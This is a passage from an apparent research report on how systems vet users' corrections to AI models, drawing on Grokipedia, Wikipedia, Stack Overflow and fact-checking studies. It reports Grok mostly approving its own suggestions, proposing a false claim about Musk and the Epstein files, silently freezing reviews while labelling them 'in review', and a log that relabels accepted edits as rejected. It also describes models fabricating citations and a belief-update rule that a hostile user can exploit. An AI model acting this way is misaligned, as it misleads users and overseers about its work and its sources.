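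There is only weak evidence for saving money by sending just the difficult cases to an expensive model. Do Rosario and Atef simulated a system that accepted Jev's verdict when Jev was confident and otherwise used Astra's. It cost $2.92 per 1,000 claims, about a third of the price of using Astra for everything, and its overall score was similar. However, it passed 19% of unsupported claims, compared with Astra's 14%. Sending a similar share of claims to Astra at random cost $2.81, and the test was too small to show that choosing by confidence worked any better.

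Jev's confidence was more useful for deciding what to accept without further checks. Its most confident verdicts covered 35% of claims and passed 2.1% of the unsupported claims in that group. The confidence cut-off was chosen and tested on the same claims, so results might be worse on new ones. A gate could accept the corrections Jev confidently passes and, for the rest, use the other checks according to how many people would see an error and how much harm it would do.

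Checking several corrections together can save even more. Song and colleagues had GPT-5.5 check all the comments in a review in one call, so it read the paper once instead of once per comment. This cost 7.7% as much as checking each comment separately with more reasoning. It also worked slightly better. Given one correct comment and one containing an error, the model rated the wrong one as more suspicious 68% of the time, up from 63% with separate checks. A company could group corrections about the same document this way, as long as it doesn't delay urgent ones to fill a batch.

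## What happened when such checks met real contributors?

The closest public example of a check on human users' corrections is Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that the AI model Grok writes and edits. Readers suggest changes to its articles, and Grok decides which to accept. Public records show how fast Grok decides and how often it approves suggestions, but not how often its decisions are right. Wikipedia and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, have much better data on how checks affect contributors, although people there mostly correct other people's writing.

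### How Grok reviews corrections to its own articles

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025 with more than 800,000 articles. *Anyone can try to edit Grokipedia 0.2* (Hart, 2025) describes how readers suggest changes. They highlight a passage, click "Suggest Edit" and fill in a form with a summary of the change. Replacement text and supporting sources are optional. Grok then accepts or rejects the suggestion, gives its reasons and makes any change itself.

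Sources are optional, so a reader can get a correction accepted without supplying evidence. Grok might look for evidence on its own, but Hart found no published guidelines on sourcing, so it's unclear whether Grok does, or whether it even opens the sources readers attach.

Few Grokipedia articles received any suggestions at first. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) counted 13,116 suggestions from 4,506 authors by 24 November 2025, on 4,730 pages, or about half of one percent of the encyclopedia.

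Grok's decisions weren't always consistent. Musk's biography included a quotation that linked the fall of Rome to low birth rates. One user suggested verifying the statement, and Grok rejected this as unnecessary. Grok then accepted a similar request in different words and added the kind of information it had just called unnecessary. Hart also found repeated requests to understate how many people died in the Holocaust, but Grok rejected those.

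Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) cites data from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism showing that Grok accepted 70% of human suggestions and about two-thirds of its own. By February 2026, Grok was making more than three-quarters of all suggestions, so it was mostly judging its own work. On 31 January, Grok suggested adding to Musk's entry that the Epstein files had never mentioned him, although the batch released the day before mentioned him several times.

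### Why an approval rate can't show accuracy

A 70% acceptance rate may sound like the record of a fairly careful reviewer, but a careless one could have the same rate. With the same $p$, $t$ and $f$ as before, the overall approval rate is

$$A = p\,t + (1-p)\,f.$$

Suppose 70% of suggestions are true. A perfect gate accepts exactly those, so its approval rate is 70%. A gate that ignores the evidence and accepts 70% of suggestions at random has the same approval rate, but out of 1,000 suggestions it accepts 210 false ones, while the perfect gate accepts none.

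Grok also rejects suggestions for reasons other than accuracy. It once suggested adding to US Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's article that she had refused an interview with a Fox News host, then rejected its own suggestion because the dispute was too minor. An encyclopedia has good reasons to leave out trivial facts, but these rejections make the approval rate even harder to interpret as a measure of accuracy.

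There seems to be no published audit that checks a sample of Grok's decisions against reliable sources.

PolitiFact (2025) reviewed the articles themselves and found passages that departed from Wikipedia's text and had no citation, cited sources that didn't support them, or were misleading or opinionated. It didn't review Grok's decisions about corrections, but a model that attaches the wrong source to its own text may also misjudge the sources that readers send.

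### When the decisions stopped

Grok took a median of about three minutes to decide on a suggested edit in the first few months, according to Tow Center data cited in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026). The decisions stopped around 24 April 2026. Grok approved 12 suggestions for the article about ChatGPT that day, but every later one was still waiting when DiResta and Robertson published in August.

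DiResta and Robertson tested the system with an undisputed fact, SpaceX's stock market launch on 12 June. Other readers had already suggested adding it, some the day after the launch, and all these requests were still in review. They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April, and found no changes to the main text of any article.

Their wider sample covered 34,519 pages, with 13,002 suggestions waiting for a decision. Readers had sent an average of 216 a week since April, or about 3,000 in total. Many of the other 10,000 were probably already waiting when the decisions stopped. A median of three minutes can hide such a backlog, because it stays the same however long the slowest suggestions wait. An operator should also report how many corrections are waiting and how old the oldest one is.

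The site kept taking new suggestions during the freeze and labelled them "in review", but it approved none of them. Contributors went on spending time on corrections that nobody was going to review. One frequent contributor wrote that someone at xAI had acknowledged the problem but couldn't give him an update.

People who never visit Grokipedia may still receive outdated information from its frozen articles through AI systems that cite them. DiResta and Robertson report that Ahrefs, a web analytics company, found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in answers from AI systems, most often ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode.

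The records of past decisions had changed too. Each suggestion refers to a highlighted passage, and Grokipedia appears to have rewritten many of its articles on 14 March. Where the rewrite removed or altered the passage, the log then showed accepted suggestions as "rejected", with the message "Highlighted section not found." The Tow Center's archive lists 10 accepted suggestions for the article on the actress Prunella Scales from the week of the launch. Nine later appeared as rejected, although the article still seemed to include their content.

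An auditor who sampled rejected suggestions from this log would have included some that had been accepted. DiResta and Robertson report that the system approved 76.5% of factual suggestions before the freeze. If they calculated this from the altered log, the original rate may have been higher. Their figure also seems to combine suggestions from people and from Grok, so it doesn't show that Grok had become more lenient since the Tow Center measured 70% for people alone. To avoid such confusion, a gate should never overwrite a past decision, and it should record a technical failure separately from a refusal.

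Grokipedia was processing suggestions again by the end of September 2026. Mynet's *Grokipedia aylar sonra yeniden harekete geçti* describes a test by The Verge in which Grok accepted a release date for a video game. A request for a new article about Meta's Muse chatbot remained in review. Many pages also had notes about a recent check of all their references, although the Honolulu page was last checked about seven months earlier.

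ETV Bharat's *Elon Musk's Grokipedia Gets A Newly Refreshed Design* (2026) reports that version 0.3 followed on 30 September, with a redesigned page for tracking live edits. That should make new decisions easier to monitor. It is unclear what happened to the 13,002 suggestions waiting in August.

### What Wikipedia found when it asked for sources

Wikipedia publishes most edits immediately and relies on other editors to undo bad ones. When a newcomer tries to save more than 50 new characters without a reference, a feature called Reference Check asks for one. The newcomer can add a reference or decline and give a reason. The software allows the edit either way and doesn't read any source the newcomer adds.

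The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, tested the check in 11 languages in early 2024. *Reference Check AB Test Analysis* (Neisler, 2024) covered users who had no account or had made at most 100 edits. Half were randomly assigned to a group that could receive the request, and the other half couldn't receive it. In the group without the check, only about 21% of edits that added content included a new reference. Corrections to a chat assistant would probably include sources even less often, because Wikipedia's contributors can see references throughout its articles.

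The table covers the edits that triggered the check, or would have triggered it in the other group.

| Published edits | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 9,078 | 8,255 |
| Included a new reference | 624 | 3,269 |
| Other editors undid within 48 hours | 2,320 | 1,934 |
| Survived 48 hours | 6,758 | 6,321 |

The check greatly increased the number of edits with references, and the share of edits that other editors undid fell from 25.6% to 23.4%. But some people gave up when they saw the request for a reference. The completion rate fell by 10% overall and by 24% on mobile devices, where adding a reference is probably harder.

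With the check, there were 386 fewer edits that other editors undid, but also 437 fewer that survived. If surviving edits were good and the others bad, the check would be worthwhile only if the harm from a bad edit was at least 1.13 times the benefit from a good one. This rough estimate assumes that the two groups would otherwise have published similar numbers of edits. It also leaves out the value of the extra references, which help later readers check the claims.

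References also became a weaker sign of quality once the software prompted people to add them. In this comparison, editors undid 14.8% of the edits with references when the check was on, compared with 9.6% when it was off. People who add a source without a prompt may be more careful, whereas a prompt also leads less careful people to add one. A company that finds corrections with sources are usually right shouldn't expect them to be as reliable once it requires sources from everyone.

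A strict requirement could do much more damage than a request. In the group with the check, people published 4,986 edits without adding a reference, and 3,535 of them survived for 48 hours. A rule against edits without references would have blocked those 3,535 along with the 1,451 that other editors undid. Some people would have found a source if they had to, but others would have left. Surviving for 48 hours doesn't prove that an edit is true, since a mistake on an obscure page may go unnoticed for longer.

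A later test on the English Wikipedia found similar benefits and a smaller cost on mobile devices. Wikimedia Foundation's *Run a controlled experiment to evaluate impact of Reference Check at en.wiki* gives results from November and December 2025:

| Result | Desktop, without → with | Mobile, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving edits with a new reference | 30.7% → 68.2% | 2.8% → 48.9% |
| Edits that other editors undid | 24.5% → 22.1% | 43.6% → 33.3% |
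| Attempts to save that succeeded | 94.0% → 87.6% | 74.1% → 69.4% |

The increase in references and the fall in completed edits were statistically significant. The fall in edits that others undid was less certain, since under the most cautious analysis it could have been due to chance. The Foundation decided to turn the check on by default for newcomers.

Neisler's earlier test suggests that the request doesn't necessarily drive people away permanently. Those who saw it and saved their edit were 16% more likely to return in their second month and make an edit that survived. But this comparison left out people who gave up when they saw the request, so it can't show whether the check kept more contributors overall.

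Contributors abandoned some edits when asked for a source, which is a reason for an assistant to ask users for one only when its own search has found nothing.

### What reviewers turn down on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow has people review many changes before they appear. Users with fewer than 2,000 reputation points, which they earn through activity on the site, can suggest edits to other people's posts. Two approvals generally apply the change and two rejections discard it. Shanto, Asaduzzaman and colleagues (2026) studied 3,888,805 suggestions from 2011 to May 2023 in *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow*. At two votes per suggestion, reviewing them all would have taken nearly eight million votes.

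Reviewers accepted 84.33% of the suggested edits. As with Grokipedia, the approval rate doesn't measure accuracy, because reviewers mostly judged whether an edit was worth making. Shanto and colleagues examined 690 rejected suggestions by hand. More than half made trivial or unhelpful changes to formatting, grammar or wording, and about a fifth used the edit form to ask a question, leave a comment or make another contribution that belonged elsewhere. Only 13 tried to fix a technical error but introduced incorrect or misleading information.

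About a fifth of all rejections, 147,453 suggestions, involved no judgement by a reviewer. The researchers excluded them because they had failed when another edit to the same post conflicted with them. Unlike Grokipedia's altered log, Stack Overflow's records made it possible to separate these failures from reviewers' decisions.

The researchers also tested whether models could predict reviewers' decisions. They gave three language models the text before and after each suggested edit, along with the contributor's comment. A simpler statistical model used 35 features of the edit, the post and the contributor's history. The test contained 250 accepted edits and 250 rejected ones.

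| Model | Approved, of those people accepted | Approved, of those people rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 91% | 76% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80% | 70% |
| Statistical model | 62% | 32% |

The language models approved most of the suggestions that people had rejected. Given Stack Overflow's usual mix of good and bad suggestions, GPT-4o would have approved about 75% overall, close to the rates reported for Grokipedia. So a check can have an approval rate in that range and still be poor at separating good suggestions from bad ones.

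The comparison doesn't show how well Grok performs. All three language models date from 2024 and, unlike the statistical model, could not use information about the contributor. They also had to predict reviewers' opinions about trivial edits, while checking factual corrections would mainly involve judging whether a claim is true.

The statistical model was more useful for deciding what people should review first. In a test on more than 20,000 suggestions from 2023, one setting flagged 52.3% for priority review, including 80.8% of those that reviewers had rejected. At the overall rejection rate, it would leave about 477 of every 1,000 suggestions unflagged, including about 30 that reviewers would have rejected. A site could leave the unflagged suggestions in the normal queue, or accept them automatically after a waiting period if it could tolerate that many mistakes.

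### When a few people send most of the corrections

In the Stack Overflow study, a contributor's record was the strongest signal of whether a suggestion would be accepted. Contributors whose suggestions were accepted had a previous acceptance rate of 72% on average, compared with 50% for those whose suggestions were rejected. The study counted newcomers' previous rate as zero, which widened the gap if newcomers were also rejected more often. The users with the lowest reputation submitted about a quarter of all suggestions, and reviewers accepted 66% of theirs.

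A contributor's good record is a reason to check their next correction later, but it isn't evidence that the correction is true. Someone who is reliable about film release dates may know little about medicine. Reviewers may also have been more lenient towards people with a high reputation, in which case a model trained on the reviewers' decisions would learn the same bias.

Relying on past acceptance would be particularly risky on a site where a few people submit many of the corrections. DiResta and Robertson found that 13 people had made 42.6% of the human suggestions in their Grokipedia sample, nearly 40,000 in total. The most active had sent more than 8,000 corrections to about 4,000 pages. If 2% of these were false and Grok accepted them all, one person would have introduced 160 errors. The errors could also share a cause, such as an unreliable website the person often used.

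The overall approval rate may also hide a lower rate for less active contributors. Suppose Grok accepted 90% of suggestions from the 13 most active people and 70% of human suggestions overall. It would then have accepted only about 55% of suggestions from the other contributors, more than half of whom made just one. Operators should therefore report results separately for newcomers and frequent contributors.

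Human suggestions are easier to audit because just 13 people made more than two-fifths of them. Checking 50 accepted suggestions from each of these people would take 650 checks. If one person's corrections had an unusually high error rate, the operator could then review the rest of that person's changes.

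## What can a gate do when there is no authoritative source?

Anyone can check a gate's decision about a game's release date against the publisher's announcement. But many true corrections have no published answer, and a gate that requires an authoritative source will reject all of these. A gate therefore needs other ways to test claims and a place to store the ones it can't test.

### Where the source-type rule stored nothing

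In Li and colleagues' tests on AI agents, the source-type rule led to right answers 90% of the time in two types of scenario but never in a third, which they call "mixed".

A mixed scenario gives the agents a background fact and, in a later round, a second text that depends on it. In an invented example, the first text says that a county has moved its archive to Mill Street, and the second says that the Mill Street building closes on Fridays. Someone who wants to know which day the archive closes needs both facts.

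In these scenarios the rule accepted no claims, true or false, with any of the four models, probably because none of the texts carried the official label that the rule requires. The store was therefore empty, so the reader answered "unknown" and scored zero.

Refusing every claim wasn't clearly the right policy. With Qwen, the gate that accepts every claim stored 15 true claims and 5 false ones in the mixed scenarios. Storing none of them would have been better only if a false claim did more than three times as much harm as a true one did good.

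### Why the source is missing

What a gate should try next depends on why it can't find an authoritative source. The table gives an invented correction for each case.

| Why no source settles it | Example | What the gate can try |
|---|---|---|
| The event is too new | "The town bridge closed an hour ago" | Store the claim as a report with an expiry time, and search again soon |
| Only people on the spot know | "The projector in room 12 needs the amplifier on" | Test it, or ask the person responsible |
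| The fact is obscure | "The village mill burned down in 1911, not 1921" | Ask for a photo of the record |
| The records are in a language with few online sources | "The temple festival is in March" | Search in that language, or ask a reviewer who reads it |
| People dispute who the authority is | "That island belongs to our country" | Store who claims what |
| It is a matter of taste | "That isn't the best film about the war" | Save it as the user's preference |

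With the bridge, as with the museum's changed hours, an older page isn't evidence against the claim.

An obscure fact usually has a record somewhere, even if no search engine can reach it. For example, a pupil who disputes the date of a fire might be able to photograph a page in the parish register. Workplace knowledge is often not written down, so asking a teacher for a document to support a correction about a projector would achieve nothing.

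Researchers know little about how gates would perform in languages with few online sources. *Automatic Fact-checking in English and Telugu* (2025) notes that most fact-checking research has used English. Its claims in Telugu, a major language of southern India, are translations from English. They test whether models can judge a claim written in Telugu, but not whether a system can find facts recorded only in Telugu sources.

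Models also judge evidence less reliably in languages with less text available. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* tested models on the same 190 claims in English, German, Greek and Romanian. Editing the evidence to make it misleading cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 80% to 17% in English. Damaged evidence did more harm in the languages with less text. Machine-translating the Greek and Romanian claims into English closed much, but not all, of the gap. Greek and Romanian both have large amounts of text online, so results could be worse for languages that don't.

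In a dispute over an island, each government may publish an official map that shows the island as its own. Under the source-type rule, the gate would have authoritative support for both claims and would abstain indefinitely. It could instead store "Both countries claim the island", which the two maps support. But this approach suits only disputes between serious sources. For example, "Some people say you can see the Great Wall from the Moon" is true, but it would mislead most pupils who read it.

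Evidence can't settle a matter of taste, so the gate shouldn't require any. A school that needs a shared answer can hold a vote.

### No evidence is not evidence against

Fact-checking datasets such as AVeriTeC have separate labels for refuted claims and claims with too little evidence. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) points out that a claim can be true even when the available evidence doesn't settle it.

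*LLMpedia* (2026) explicitly instructs a model choosing between these labels to mark a claim as refuted only if the evidence contains something incompatible with it. If the claim dates a company to 1850 and the evidence gives 1920, the evidence refutes it. If the evidence doesn't mention the company's founding, the verdict must be "insufficient". Without this rule, a model tends to treat missing information as refutation and marks too many claims as false.

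Suppose teachers send a gate 100 true corrections about their own schools. A search finds support for 20, outdated pages that contradict 5, and nothing about the other 75. A gate that labels missing evidence separately from contradiction keeps the 75 on a list of pending claims, while a gate that uses one label for both rejects all 80 as false.

At first the shared store looks the same under either gate, because neither has added the 75 claims, but differences appear later. A gate that reuses its verdicts to save money will reject the same fact from the next teacher without searching again. A teacher who is told that the correction is false has little reason to come back with a photo. If the company trains a verifier model on past decisions, its training data will include 80 true claims labelled as false.

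Silence does count against a claim if a search would probably have found something had the claim been true. Bayes' rule shows how much:

$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{silence})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{silence})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{P(\text{silence} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{silence} \mid \text{false})}$$

Suppose a pupil reports that the Harbour Museum burned down last week, and the gate starts by giving the report a 50% chance of being true. News sites would almost certainly have covered the fire, so a search would find nothing perhaps 5% of the time if the report were true, and nearly always if it were false. An empty search therefore lowers the probability from 50% to about 5%. For the teacher's correction about the projector in room 12, a search would find nothing 99% of the time even if the teacher were right, so an empty search lowers the probability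 only from 50% to 49.7%.

Current systems are bad at recognising when evidence is missing or mixed. Pavlíček and colleagues report that no system in the 2025 AVeriTeC competition scored above 0.1 out of 1 on either claims with too little evidence or claims with conflicting evidence. They also cite research in which large models answered instead of abstaining when they lacked evidence, while small models abstained or made mistakes even when they had enough.

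The static half of Li and colleagues' benchmark includes high-stakes cases in which the right action was to abstain. None of the four models abstained in these cases, and the source-type rule abstained in only 10% of them. The models could still withhold a claim by asking for evidence or keeping it private, so they did not necessarily accept every claim.

A model that often declines to decide can still perform well. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) tested five older models on 61,523 claims in many languages. GPT-4o performed best and also declined most often.

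### Trying the correction out

A gate can check some corrections by running them. Pu, Tang and Zhang (2026), in *COUNTERMEM*, describe an AI agent that does this with corrections to its own failed actions, not with corrections from users. After a failure, a language model proposes up to four small changes. The system runs each one from a copy of the original starting point and calculates the improvement,

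$$\Delta = U(\text{changed action}) - U(\text{original action}),$$

where $U$ is a score from 0 to 1, such as the share of software tests that the action passes. A change qualifies for storage only if $\Delta$ is greater than 0.05.

For example, a database query for people aged at least 18 might use "age > 18", which leaves out everyone who is exactly 18. The system changes the condition to "age >= 18", reruns the query on the same data and checks whether the result is now right.

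The method worked much better when it tested proposed changes before storing them. With gpt-oss-120b, an open model from 2025, the full method raised average scores across mathematics, coding, database queries and logic problems by 18.5 points for one agent design and 8.2 points for another. When the system stored changes without testing them, the gains fell to 5.2 and 2.1 points.

A tested correction can still be wrong for a similar task. For example, a query for people strictly over 18 should keep "age > 18", even if a correction changed that comparison in an earlier query. COUNTERMEM therefore stores each correction with the conditions under which it applies. On tasks that resembled earlier ones but needed a different answer, removing these conditions raised the rate of harmful use from 11.8% to 34.2%. A gate for users' corrections should record similar limits, so that it doesn't apply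 a correction about the projector in room 12 to every projector in the school.

The same approach could work for a user's correction to a spreadsheet formula, a piece of code or the steps for using a program. It can't work for the 1911 mill fire, because the event can't be rerun. The approach also needs a reliable test. In the database tasks, the checker compared each result with a reference answer, which a company usually won't have for its own questions. Pu and colleagues also warn that tests may miss some cases, so a correction can pass and still be wrong on untested inputs.

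### Sending the claim to someone who would know

If the gate can't test a correction, a person may be able to confirm it. *Plant Memory* (Raj, 2026) describes a system for factories, where experienced technicians often know causes of machine failures that are missing from the records. The system extracts facts from maintenance records and stores each one with a confidence score, the supporting text and a status of proposed, verified or rejected. Reviewers see the least certain facts first, and the system logs the name of whoever verifies or rejects each one.

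The system also writes a question about the cause of a failure if a machine has failed in the same way at least twice and fewer than half of those failures have a well-supported cause. It suggests asking the technician who has handled those failures most often. The answer enters the review queue as a proposed fact. If the technician names a cause that isn't in the system's vocabulary, an engineer decides whether to add it.

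These answers fill gaps in a maintenance database rather than correct a language model, but a shared assistant could treat workplace corrections the same way, for instance by sending the claim about the projector to the school's technician. Choosing reviewers by what they have worked on, as Raj's system does, would help because a senior manager may never have worked on the projector.

In Raj's test on 28 questions about invented maintenance records, the system ranked the right cause first 82.1% of the time, while the most common cause typed in the records was right 53.6% of the time. These results don't show whether human review works, because no technicians took part and the simulated reviewer verified only facts from structured columns in the records. Raj describes technicians' willingness to verify facts as the main operational risk.

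A reviewer's name on a fact also doesn't guarantee that this person checked it. The prototype has no login system, so it can't confirm who made a decision. It also lets a reviewer verify all facts above a chosen confidence level at once, possibly without anyone having read them.

Review takes a lot of time too. At five minutes each, 1,000 pending corrections would occupy one full-time reviewer for about two weeks.

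### Letting weak beliefs give way

A gate could also depend on how confident the system is in its current answer. If the model was only guessing, a user's word may be better than the guess. The system in *Truth for Believable AI* (Cochinescu, 2026) gives each stored belief a confidence from 0 to 1, and accepts a correction if that confidence is below 0.75 or if a document in its collection supports the correction.

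The confidence is the lower of two measures. One is the average probability the model assigned to the words of its answer. The other is how often the model gave the same answer when the system asked it eight more times.

Cochinescu tested the rule on a very small model, with half a billion parameters, using 60 facts about countries' capitals. A program generated the corrections instead of human users, and about half of them were false.

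| What the system already held | True corrections accepted | False corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A belief that the correction contradicted | 12 of 27 | 19 of 131 |
| Nothing on the subject | 93 of 93 | 62 of 62 |

Cochinescu attributes the seemingly encouraging difference in the first row to the documents. They covered 34 of the 60 countries, and only one was out of date. The test therefore provides little evidence about how well belief strength works where no documents exist.

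The second row is closer to the problem of obscure or local facts. If the store holds nothing on a subject, the rule accepts whatever the user says about it. In Li and colleagues' tests, the reader also nearly always repeated a false claim that was alone in the store.

Cochinescu acknowledges that a hostile user could rewrite any of the system's weakly held beliefs without evidence. The system would accept the change even if its own documents contradicted it, because it uses them only to support corrections.

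The design also favours whoever makes the first correction. An accepted correction receives a confidence of 0.85, which is above the threshold. Suppose the system has a weak belief about the date of the mill fire, and a pupil replaces it with a wrong date. The system accepts this without evidence, but a second pupil who knows the right date now needs a document. Giving accepted corrections a lower confidence would solve this problem, but the answer could then change with every message.

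A model can be confident in an outdated answer. In Cochinescu's test, the model named a former capital with an average word probability of 0.94. If the other measure was also high, the model would have kept this wrong answer under the rule unless the user could point to a document.

Belief strength is therefore better for choosing which corrections to check than for deciding which to accept. When a user disputes an answer the model was unsure about, the gate could search harder or move the correction up the reviewers' queue.

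### Keeping a claim without vouching for it

A gate that can't test a claim or find someone to review it can still store the claim and restrict how it is used. One option is to save it only for the user who sent it. If a teacher sends advice about a projector, the model would use it in that teacher's later chats, and a mistake would affect nobody else. This makes sense only while no evidence supports or contradicts the claim.

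Other teachers may need the projector, though. The gate could share the claim as a report, such as "A teacher said in October that the projector needs the amplifier on. Nobody has confirmed this." Readers can try the advice and tell the assistant whether it worked. The gate should delete the report if nobody confirms it within a set time.

In Raj's system, for example, connected AI agents can add only proposed facts and are instructed to describe such facts as unverified.

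An unverified claim can still influence an answer. When the system ranks possible causes of a failure, it gives more weight to a technician's unverified statement about the machine (1.2) than to a verified fact from a work order (1). That weighting may be reasonable for a technician who has repaired the machine for years, but it would be a poor rule for anonymous users.

The label must also identify the source of the claim. Cochinescu's system never states a user's claim as plain fact, but it introduces the claim with "I believe", which a reader would take for the model's own uncertainty. "A teacher reported" better helps the reader judge the claim, because teachers at the school have probably used the projector.

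### Does this favour people whose knowledge is already in print?

A gate can apply the same rule to everyone and still serve some people much worse than others. Suppose it accepts 90% of true corrections that have an official source online and none that lack one. If 80% of true corrections about the capital have such a source, the gate accepts 72% of them. If only 20% of true corrections about a remote district have one, it accepts 18%.

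The district probably needs corrections more, because a model trained on little text about a place is likely to make more mistakes about it. The problem would be hard to see in the overall figures, because if 95% of true corrections concern the capital, the gate accepts 69% of all true corrections, almost the same as the capital's own rate.

A gate could require less evidence for claims about a district with few online sources, but the district's residents would suffer most from the resulting errors. If someone falsely reports that the local clinic has changed its opening hours, the people who arrive to find it closed will mostly live nearby, and they would have few other pages online to check the hours against.

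A better answer to the objection is to accept more kinds of evidence while keeping the same standard of proof. A photo of the notice on a clinic's door is good evidence of the clinic's opening hours, and so is confirmation from a nurse who works there. A reviewer who reads the local language could check a newspaper that the search missed.

How well this answer works depends on how much the company will pay for it. Ranking corrections by how many people will read the model's answer is a sensible way to save money, but it always puts the district's corrections last. A company could reserve some reviewer time for them. It should also have people audit samples of refused corrections by region and language.

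## How can a false correction arrive with a citation that looks sound?

A false claim can come with any kind of evidence that a gate accepts. *Citation laundering* means making a false claim look supported by citing a source that doesn't support it, or that only repeats the claim's original source. This can happen unintentionally. A pupil who believes the myth about the Great Wall might ask another chatbot for a reference and paste it into the correction without looking it up.

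There seem to be no published figures on how often users' false corrections come with citations that look sound. The best evidence comes from research papers, because anyone can check their references, and from Li and colleagues' tests on AI agents.

### References to works that don't exist

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, asked 13 language models to list references in 40 areas of computer science, then searched databases and the web for each one. Of the roughly 332,000 references they could process, 50.3% matched no real publication. The share ranged from 14% for a DeepSeek model to 95% for a Tencent model, with GPT-5 at 51%.

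The newest of these models came out in September 2025, so current ones may do better. Turning on web search made no consistent difference, but the researchers used a third-party service that may not have activated each company's full search tools.

The models were least reliable on recent work. About 28% of the references they dated to 2000 were made up, compared with 99% of those dated to 2025. This is a problem for corrections, which often concern recent changes.

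Some published papers cite invented references. Xu and colleagues checked 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security. They found 739 invalid ones, of which 603 were untraceable and 136 had seriously wrong details. The share of papers with at least one invalid reference averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025. The timing fits the spread of AI writing tools, but the researchers couldn't establish the cause. Some of the untraceable works may be real documents that only people inside an organisation can see.

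*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) classifies 100 invented references from 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. GPTZero, an AI-detection company, found them by scanning 4,841 of the accepted papers. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper before acceptance, but one reference still had "Firstname Lastname" in place of an author.

A gate can catch many such references with an existence check, which looks up the cited work. Xu and colleagues' software searches for the title in bibliographic databases and then on the web. It compares the closest match with the cited title letter by letter, and flags the reference if their similarity is below 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even in a long title, a difference of one or two words is enough for the software to flag the reference.

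This works well on completely invented references, which made up 66 of the 100 in Ansari's study. Another 27 mixed real and false details, such as real authors with the wrong title. Of the 100 references, 33 included a working identifier or link that led to an unrelated paper. This was the main fault in four of them and accompanied another fault in the other 29. A check that only tested whether the link opened would have passed all 33.

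The gate therefore has to confirm that the title, authors, date and link all belong to the same publication. *sciwrite-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) describes software that does this for research papers. When a reference has no identifier, the software retrieves up to ten possible matches and multiplies separate scores for the title, authors, year and place of publication. It accepts the best match if its combined score is at least 0.70. Because the scores are multiplied, one low score can rule out a match. For example, a title score of 0.95 and an author score of 0.2 give a combined score of at most 0.19.

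Checking whether a reference exists also raises false alarms. Xu and colleagues' software flagged 2,530 references, but 1,301 were real publications that it had failed to match, and another 490 pointed to websites and other non-academic sources. The remaining 739 were invalid, so rejecting every flagged reference would have blocked more real publications than invalid references. Sixteen people took about a month to sort the flagged references by hand.

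Local evidence, such as a parish register or a notice on a clinic's door, isn't in any bibliographic database, so failing to find it in one is no reason to treat it as made up.

Asking a language model whether a reference looks real is a poor substitute for looking it up. Xu and colleagues asked each of the 13 models to judge 50 valid and 50 invalid references, with web search turned on in the same third-party service. The models averaged 38%, worse than guessing. The best model, from Baidu, scored 56% by calling almost everything invalid, including 44 of the 50 valid references.

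### Real sources that don't say what the user claims

In 1980 a short letter reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients who received narcotics and had no history of addiction. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the letter had been cited more than 1,700 times by September 2026, often to support the claim that opioids aren't addictive. It cites a 2017 study which found that fewer than 20% of the works citing the letter mentioned that it covered only hospital patients. Much opioid addiction begins with use at home, which the letter didn't cover.

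The letter exists, so it passes an existence check. A support check, which compares the claim with the letter's text, could catch the misuse, but only if it does more than match words. "Addiction is rare in patients who take opioids" is close enough to the letter's wording that a word-matching check would probably pass it, even though it leaves out that the patients were in hospital and had no history of addiction. The verifier model has to check whether the source limits its finding to certain people, places or dates, and whether the correction keeps those limits.

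Samsonau's software, for example, runs such a check. It downloads the cited paper and tests whether it is the right one, since a wrong identifier could fetch another. It then finds the sections closest in meaning to the claim and uses a small language model to test whether those sections alone support it. If the result is negative, the software picks out the most relevant sentences, matches them to the paper's text and repeats the test.

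Reading only the closest sections of a paper saves time, but the model may miss a limit on the result that appears in another section. The full text may also be unavailable. In Samsonau's example of a typical paper with 50 references, the software can download the full text of only 30.

The text of a cited paper can also still support a claim after a journal has retracted the paper, for example because its authors made up the data. Samsonau's software therefore also compares references with a list of about 60,000 retracted works.

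It's unclear how well the software judges whether a source supports the claim it's cited for. In its best-known test, it found 67 of 68 planted errors, but these were citations with no entry in the reference list and broken links within the paper, which can be found without reading any source.

Misrepresented sources may be far more common in research papers than invented ones. A 2017 review of 15 studies, cited by Samsonau, estimated that 14.5% of citations, or about one in seven, misrepresented their source, mostly in serious ways. Xu and colleagues' 739 invalid references come to about one in 3,000. The two figures cover different papers, and Xu and colleagues describe theirs as a likely lower bound, but the gap is very large. For published papers, a gate would catch many more bad citations by reading the source than by confirming that it exists. References that a user got from a chatbot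 need both checks.

In a small example of the problem, Samsonau's paper reports that Xu and colleagues documented "the same fabricated citation in 16 independent papers." The 16 papers did share a faulty reference, but it gave the wrong title for a real work, possibly because a website's "cite" button supplied that title.

A company can't assume that reviewers have already made these comparisons. Fang and colleagues examined the reviewer guidelines of six conferences and found that none explained how to assess whether a citation supports its claim. In their interviews with 12 reviewers, participants treated citations as a low priority and checked only some of them. In Xu and colleagues' survey of 30 reviewers, about three-quarters said they did not check references thoroughly.

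Someone who believes opioids aren't addictive could also cite one of the later papers instead of the 1980 letter. If the paper contains that claim explicitly, the citation passes the support check. Three such papers might look like strong confirmation, even if the claim in all three came from the same letter.

### Many sources with one origin

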